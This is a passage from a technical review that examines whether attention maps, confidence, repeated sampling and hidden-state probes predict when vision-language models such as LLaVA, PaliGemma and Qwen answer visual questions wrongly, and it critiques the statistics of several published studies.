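The drop of 2.0 points on 200 questions is a net loss of four correct answers. If only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would still occur by chance one time in eight. Mann and colleagues don't state how many object identification questions there were, so the 8.3-point drop on those could be one error in 12 questions or four in 48. The caption of a related figure gives an average accuracy drop of 30.1% for disabling single neurons, which contradicts the table.

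Mann and colleagues disabled many more neurons in PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which they tested on 100 questions. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 97% to 96% with 1,000 random neurons disabled, about half of the layer. Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 55% to 57% with 2,000 disabled. They conclude that these models spread the relevant information widely, while LLaVA depends on a fragile late bottleneck.

The comparison doesn't establish that difference. They disabled neurons in LLaVA's last layer, where no later layer could compensate, but in earlier layers of the other two models. They also didn't disable half of a layer in LLaVA. Qwen2-VL's starting accuracy was only 55%, so if the questions were mostly yes/no, even severe damage could hardly have lowered it. Some of the figures are doubtful too. PaliGemma lost 0.7 points when its top ten neurons were disabled, which is impossible in a single run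 on 100 questions. After an entire MLP layer was bypassed, Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 60% in one paper and 65% in the other, although both list the gain as 5 points.

Even with better numbers, these experiments would show which neurons affect answers in the late layers, not why focused attention fails to predict correctness.

### Language priors

In the collar example, the rest of the model added −3 before using what was in the photograph. This tendency to answer from learned associations, regardless of the image, is called a language prior. Liu and colleagues consider it one likely cause of wrong answers when attention is well placed. They also suggest that models underuse visual evidence just as language models sometimes fail to use relevant passages in long documents, especially when much of the text is irrelevant.

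Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Look on Demand* that a VLM kept surprisingly high accuracy on benchmark questions without the images. This shows that language priors can produce correct answers, and they probably produce wrong ones too. Training rewards the right answer whether or not the model uses the image, so a model can learn to rely on the text.

Their evidence from attention is less convincing. In every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B they examined, text tokens had higher scores before the softmax than image tokens, by a factor of about 2.5 on average. But attention weights depend on the difference between scores, not their ratio. Scores of 5 and 2 would give a text token about 20 times the weight of an image token, while scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would give it only 1.35 times the weight, although the ratio is 2.5 in both cases. The comparison also doesn't separate correct answers from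 incorrect ones.

A more direct measure compares the model's output with and without the image. Yang and colleagues calculate

OIC = Σ_v p_v log(p_v / p′_v),

where p_v is the probability of word v with the image and p′_v is its probability without it. OIC, short for output-image correlation, is 0 if the image makes no difference. If the image raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.9 and no other answer than "No" is possible, OIC is 0.23. The value is the same whether "Yes" is right or wrong, so OIC measures influence, not accuracy. In LLaVA-1.5, it usually increased through the layers but sometimes dropped suddenly, and Yang and colleagues illustrate such a drop with a wrong answer. They don't report how often similar drops accompany correct answers.

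### Lost visual detail

A focused map is also of little use if the attended patch doesn't contain the detail needed to answer. If the image encoder gives a neck with a thin collar almost the same vector as a bare neck, no later layer can reliably distinguish them. The large gains from enlarged crops on TextVQA suggest this happens with small text. On V*, however, a crop with no new pixels helped almost as much as a detailed one, so lost detail can't explain every error in fine-grained tasks.

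This explanation differs from a language prior in where the failure occurs, although the output may be the same. Without usable information about the collar, the model has to rely on its prior, and when the image signal is weak, even a modest prior determines the answer. A wrong answer that matches the one the model gives without the image could therefore result from either problem or both.

### Late drift

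Attention may be concentrated on the right region in the middle layers and shift away from it later. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B on V* with a tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the image by writing the coordinates of a box. They selected cases where the answer was wrong and the box barely overlapped the correct region, then divided the average attention per patch in each region by the average for the whole image. The correct region received more attention than the model's box in the middle layers, but less in the late layers.

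This is good evidence that a map's location can change within a single wrong answer, but weaker evidence that the change causes the error. As in the picture puzzles, the late attention may follow a decision the model has already made. The finding also concerns coordinates, which a model doesn't have to give when it answers "Yes" or "No".

Late drift would make the choice of layer crucial. Wu and colleagues also looked for the layer in which Qwen3-VL-8B attended most strongly to the correct region on VisualCoT questions. Layer 22 was the best layer most often, but in only 19.3% of cases. A heatmap from any fixed layer may therefore miss the relevant attention in many answers. Comparing layers might be more useful. If middle and late maps highlight different places more often in wrong answers, the disagreement would be a warning sign that requires no annotated region. Wu and colleagues didn't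 test this on correct answers.

Yang and colleagues propose a related warning sign, a sudden increase in attention entropy. Their method corrects the model's hidden states when entropy is high and its output when OIC is low. On one set of POPE questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.8% to 89.2%, or to 86.5% without the entropy-based part. But two earlier methods that use neither measure also reached 89.2%, so the gain doesn't confirm that rising entropy identifies the cause of an error. In Mann and colleagues' data, LLaVA's entropy rises at the last layer on average, which suggests that such an increase is common in correct answers too.

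### Questions that need a wide view

A model can also answer correctly when its attention is scattered. For "Is this a rainy day?", combining the wet street, grey sky and umbrellas may be more useful than focusing on any single patch.

Counting is harder for a different reason. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so its output is a weighted average of value vectors. Suppose every baseball player has the same value vector p. The output is p whether the head puts a weight of one third on each of three players or a quarter on each of four. Perfect attention to the players therefore doesn't by itself pass their number to the next layer.

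Real players have different vectors, and a head can also encode the number of players in the total attention it gives them. If each player gets twice the weight of one fixed background token, three players receive 6/7 of the total and four receive 8/9. But if a heatmap shows only the players' patches and rescales their weights, this information is lost. For such questions, neither a tight focus nor the right number of bright areas guarantees that the model has the information it needs.

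### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these problems can occur in the same answer, but experiments could separate their effects. Pairs of photographs that differ in only one detail, such as the collar, would be especially useful because the correct answer changes while the question stays the same.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Language prior | A classifier can detect the collar from the neck patches, but the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image |
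| Lost detail | The classifier can't detect the collar, and enlarging the neck corrects the answer |
| Late drift | Attention leaves the neck in late layers, and restoring the middle-layer weights there corrects the answer |
| Need for a wide view | Narrowing the attention makes correct answers wrong |

To test symbolic detachment, researchers could run the model on the photograph with the collar, then copy the image tokens' hidden states into its run on the other photograph, starting at a chosen layer. Mann and colleagues recommend this experiment, called activation patching, for future work. If the model extracts the information it needs early, copying the states at layer 10 or later should rarely change its answer. If it extracts the information in layers 16 to 26, as Liu and colleagues' maps suggest, copying them at layer 15 should still change many answers from "No" to "Yes".

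## Head-to-head comparisons: attention against confidence, repeated sampling and hidden states

Mann and colleagues compared several predictors of correctness on the same POPE questions. The shape of attention did no better than guessing, and the model's own confidence did little better, while repeated sampling and classifiers trained on hidden states did much better. This ranking does not hold on every benchmark, and some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. A classifier trained on attention maps also clearly beat guessing, so part of the gap comes from training rather than the kind of signal.

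### The predictors on POPE

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shape (H_s, C_k) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | One run |
| Output confidence | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | One run |
| Truth margin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 | One run and the correct answer |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 | One run and labelled answers for training |
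| Self-consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Ten sampled answers |

The figures are AUROCs on the adversarial version of POPE. Output confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer.

The truth margin can't compete with the other methods in practice, because calculating it requires the correct answer. Its figures are also puzzling. Mann and colleagues say they come from the layer where the margin peaks, which appears to be the last layer in Qwen2-VL. The sign of the margin there should show whether the answer is right, so the AUROC should be close to 1, but the reported value is 0.63.

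A hidden-state probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. For LLaVA, the probe has 4,096 weights. Training it requires answers marked as right or wrong, but once trained, it adds almost no computation per answer. The probe also requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that offer a model only as an online service usually don't provide.

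Self-consistency needs no such access. The user asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. If a model asked to count baseball players answers "Four" six times and "Three" four times, self-consistency is 0.6, a warning that the answer may be unreliable. This method takes ten times the computation of a single answer.

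### Errors that the model repeats

If the model answers "Four" all ten times, self-consistency is 1, even if the picture shows three players. In the Reliability Probe study, 90.8% of unanimous answers were correct, so about one in eleven was wrong.

LLaVA's miscount of the baseball players is probably an error of this kind. Repeated sampling is unlikely to expose it with the settings Mann and colleagues used, although they suggest that the model would switch between "Four" and "Three". They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which limits the model to the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. LLaVA gave "Four" a probability of 92%, so "Four" would be the only option. The samples could differ only if the model worded its answer differently and reached another number that way.

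The same reasoning casts doubt on the POPE comparison. When a model answers only "Yes" or "No", the share of "Yes" samples depends only on the probability of "Yes" and on chance, so ten samples give a rough estimate of something that output confidence measures directly. Mann and colleagues' temperature of 0.7 makes likely answers more likely, raising a probability of 0.70 to 0.77. If the software applies the temperature before the 90% threshold, as is common, every answer with a confidence above about 0.82 gets a self-consistency of 1.

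Self-consistency should therefore add little to confidence on these questions, yet its AUROC is about 0.79, compared with about 0.54 for confidence. Mann and colleagues do not explain the gap. It could arise if the models often wrote other words before "Yes" or "No", or if the two measurements used different answers or labels. Until someone explains the gap, the POPE figures are weak evidence that self-consistency beats confidence on yes/no questions.

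Sampling is more useful when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that this reasoning makes VLMs overconfident. A likely reason is that the final answer follows naturally from the reasoning, even if the reasoning contains a mistake. Sampling the whole response again can show whether the model would reason differently, which the probability of the final word cannot show.

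### The attention probe

Mann and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict correctness from LLaVA's attention maps. They averaged the maps over heads and answer tokens, as they did for H_s and C_k, but gave the network the weight of every patch in all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per answer (32 × 576). The network reached an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.504 for H_s and 0.501 for C_k in the same comparison.

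The network could use information that entropy and cluster count discard, such as where attention falls and how it changes from layer to layer. It may also have used how much attention went to the image, because the formula for its input uses the weights before rescaling. Mann and colleagues did not test which of these mattered.

The AUROC of 0.725 may understate how much information attention contains. The network has about 19 million weights, but if it was trained on the 1,000 POPE questions, it had only 600 to 800 examples, since one paper describes a training share of 60% and the other 80%. A network that large can easily memorise details of so few examples that do not help with new ones. The test set would have had about 200 answers, so chance alone could also shift the AUROC by about 0.07 in either direction.

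This network was trained on hundreds of maps labeled by whether the answer was right, and it could give any patch in any layer its own positive or negative weight. It might have learned, for example, that slightly more attention to one corner in layer 20 goes with errors. A person reading a heatmap can't find such patterns, because they usually see one map, often from one layer, and judge it by whether the bright area is compact and in a sensible place. The result supports a relationship between attention weights and correctness, but it doesn't show that a focused map is a good sign.

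Training a classifier also makes a difference for other signals. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four newer models factual questions about things in photographs, such as where an actor is from. They tried to predict which answers would be correct when the model had recognised the subject. The probability of the whole answer, used directly, had an AUPRC of 0.300, against 0.296 for guessing. A classifier trained on the probabilities of the answer's tokens reached 0.536.

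The POPE table compares a trained hidden-state probe with untrained measures of attention and confidence, so it exaggerates the difference between the signals. In the fairer comparison, between trained probes, the hidden-state probe still scores higher than the attention probe on LLaVA, 0.956 to 0.725. The study doesn't include a trained version of output confidence, but training would probably add little on yes/no questions because there is only one probability to learn from.

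### Which layer to read

For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.956 for a linear probe on the best layer but only 0.620 for one on the last layer. They recommend layer 31 as a starting point, which appears to be the last layer because they number LLaVA's 32 layers from 0 to 31. Someone who followed the recommendation might therefore get the lower result.

Neither paper explains the gap. The two probes may differ in type as well as layer, because one paper also mentions a small neural network as a probe, which could detect patterns that a linear probe misses. The best layer may also be slightly earlier. A probe at layer 29 classified 86.3% of answers correctly, which would fit an AUROC of about 0.94 if right and wrong answers were equally common.

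Choosing the best of many layers can inflate a result. Mann and colleagues state that they chose the layer on separate validation data and used the test data only once, so selection is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 0.3. The difference shows that "use the hidden states" is incomplete advice, because a probe can do very well or rather badly depending on where and how it reads them.

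PaliGemma is another exception, as its best probe reached only 0.738, which is lower than self-consistency and barely higher than LLaVA's attention probe. Combining its last five layers raised this to 0.752. Mann and colleagues attribute the weaker result to PaliGemma's shallower language model and earlier use of visual information, but with only three models they can't separate these factors from other differences.

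### Confidence on other benchmarks

Output confidence looks much better outside POPE. Mann and colleagues also tested it on VQAv2, a collection of general questions about photographs, and on TextVQA:

| AUROC | VQAv2, confidence | VQAv2, probe | TextVQA, confidence | TextVQA, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
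| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

Confidence beats the probe in three of the six comparisons. The probe has a large lead on POPE, but on average it scores only 0.78, against 0.76 for confidence. For PaliGemma, a user would do better to look at the probability of the answer than to train a probe.

Confidence may predict correctness unusually poorly on POPE, because its adversarial questions tend to elicit wrong answers with high confidence. VQAv2 has a wider range of questions, and a model's confidence may be noticeably lower on the difficult ones.

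The results for LLaVA-Bench are too unreliable to add much. One paper lists 0.834 for PaliGemma's probe and the other 0.738. In the paper with the lower figure, all three models' LLaVA-Bench results match their POPE results to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The benchmark also has only 90 questions. If a fifth of them served as the test set, each AUROC would be calculated from 18 answers.

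### Probes on newer models

Hidden states have also given good results beyond the three models in the Reliability Probe study. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained probes for eight VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their probes read the hidden state of the question's last token, before the model had written any of its answer. The AUROC for predicting a hallucination was between 0.90 and 0.93 in seven models and 0.61 in the eighth, FastVLM-7B.

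This would let a system withhold an answer or pass the question to a better model before spending time on a response. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, because the 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks and the probes could learn which kinds of question the model usually gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 50% on another, and a test contains equal numbers of both. A probe that detected only which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.74, even though it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark.

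Kogilathota and colleagues' results suggest that this happens to some extent. They trained other probes on the output of the image encoder, which does not receive the question. These probes still averaged 0.69, and reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL. Without the question, a probe can only detect whether the image is of a kind that tends to cause errors. Benchmarks such as POPE also include several questions about each photograph. The description of the split does not mention keeping those questions together, so some images may appear in both the training and the test data.

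Recognising difficult questions is useful for deciding when to ask a person for help, but less useful for judging between several answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines these two uses separately in text-only models. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, solution length and the model's confidence. They could still help distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

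Attention-based probes have the same problem. An attention map may show that the picture is cluttered or that the question is about a small object, and both make errors more likely. Mann and colleagues used only POPE questions for their main comparison, which removes differences between benchmarks but not between easy and hard objects.

### Probes on changed data

A probe trained on one set of questions often does worse on another. In text-only models, *TriLens* (2026) trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The average AUROC of SAPLMA, a classifier that reads hidden states, fell from 0.778 on familiar data to 0.678 on unfamiliar data. The average for the paper's own detector, which uses the entropy of the provisional answers that the logit lens reads from each layer, fell less, from 0.907 to 0.848.

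*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found an even larger drop in performance, with both simple linear probes and more elaborate detectors performing almost at random outside their training data. The paper proposes that detectors learn cues specific to a task or dataset instead of a general sign of error.

There is less direct evidence on VLMs, but it is somewhat more encouraging. *UHP Detection* (2026) trained a small classifier on the consistency of a model's answers and tested how well it transferred between two benchmarks, AMBER and PhD. Half of its 18 published scores fell by less than 4 points out of 100, though the largest loss was 15 points. Moving between these benchmarks is a mild change, since both use yes/no questions. Vo and colleagues took probes trained on famous people, places, logos and paintings and tested them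 on plants and animals. Probes for whether the model had recognised the subject transferred better than probes for whether it would then answer correctly.

Moving a detector to a different model is harder still. LLaVA's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, PaliGemma's 2,048 and Qwen2-VL's 3,584, so a probe built for one model cannot be used on another. The detector in *HALMES* (2026) could be applied to a second VLM, but its AUROC fell from above 0.90 to 0.80 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the passages that had no hallucinations. *HALMES* attributes this partly to differences in how the models distribute their attention.

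Changing the images can do just as much damage to signals that need no training. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used ViLP, a benchmark that pairs each question with one picture that fits common knowledge and one that contradicts it. For example, a question about a banana's colour might come with a yellow banana and a blue one. The AUROC of the model's output entropy, where low entropy means high confidence, fell from 0.832 on ordinary pictures to 0.484 on contradictory ones for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 0.684 to 0.445 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

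The likely reason is the language prior, which can make the model confident in "yellow" even when the banana is blue. Repeated sampling doesn't solve this, since the model may say "yellow" every time. Park and colleagues found large losses for sampling-based methods too.

### The amount of attention against sampling

Park and colleagues also compared attention with other signals on four models and four benchmarks, none of them POPE. Their attention measure was SVAR, the total attention to the image that Jiang and colleagues introduced for captions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four benchmarks:

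| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| VAUQ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If six answers are "Four" and four are "Three", the entropy is 0.67, and if all ten are identical, it is 0.

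SVAR is at or below chance on average. Its lowest result, 0.293 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the open-ended questions of MM-Vet, means that wrong answers usually came with more attention to the image than correct ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.707 there but would have helped little on most of the other benchmarks. Differences in answer length may contribute to the low results, because attention to the image falls as a text gets longer. Jiang and colleagues also designed SVAR for single object words, not for whole answers.

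How well repeated sampling works also depends on the model. Semantic entropy is clearly better than perplexity on both LLaVA models but worse on Qwen2.5-VL, where it does about as well as guessing. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 7.05 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 for SVAR and 0.73 for VAUQ.

### Adding attention to other signals

VAUQ, the best method on average in this comparison, uses attention without judging the shape of the map. It hides the image patches with the most attention and measures how much the model's uncertainty about its answer increases. The score is

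s = H − α(H_masked − H),

where H is the entropy of the model's output, H_masked is the entropy with those patches hidden, and α sets the weight of the difference. A low score means a more trustworthy answer.

Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.3. Hiding the most attended patches raises the entropy to 0.9 for the first answer but only to 0.4 for the second. With an α of 1, the scores are −0.3 and 0.2. The model was equally confident in both answers, but only the first depended much on the patches it attended to most.

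Park and colleagues tested whether attention chooses the right patches to hide, using VisualCoT questions with annotated evidence regions:

| AUROC when the method hides | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| The whole image | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.759 |
| The most attended patches | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.772 |
| The annotated evidence | 0.786 | 0.692 | 0.777 |

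Attention did almost as well as the human annotations and beat random patches by 0.03 to 0.045. This test includes the random control that Mann and colleagues' masking experiment lacked, and it measures the effect on each answer separately. Where attention falls can therefore help predict correctness, but only after a second run of the model, because the heatmap alone doesn't show whether the highlighted area mattered.

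The method's best settings differ between benchmarks, so its published lead may be slightly overstated. The effect seems small, at least in the one case where Park and colleagues give figures. With settings chosen on MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B's AUROC on CVBench, a test of visual perception, was 0.723 instead of 0.732.

Adding attention weights to a trained probe's inputs has produced mixed results. In Vo and colleagues' test of predicting whether answers would be correct, a probe had an AUPRC of 0.627 with hidden states alone, 0.505 with attention alone and 0.553 with both. Adding attention to hidden states lowered the score, but that doesn't prove attention contained nothing new. Extra inputs can worsen overfitting, and a probe with enough training data could learn to ignore useless ones. For predicting whether the model recognised the subject, the combination was slightly better than hidden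 states alone, at 0.801 against 0.794.

These attention weights ran between neighbouring tokens at the end of the prompt, not from the answer to the image, so they are weak evidence about heatmaps. In text-only models, *ICR Probe* (2025) achieved better detection by comparing attention with changes in hidden states than by using those changes alone. In captions, Chen and colleagues improved a combined detector's AUPRC by a relative 7.6% by adding weaker scores based on output probabilities to stronger ones based on internal values. A signal that performs poorly alone can therefore be worth including, provided its errors differ from those of the other signals.
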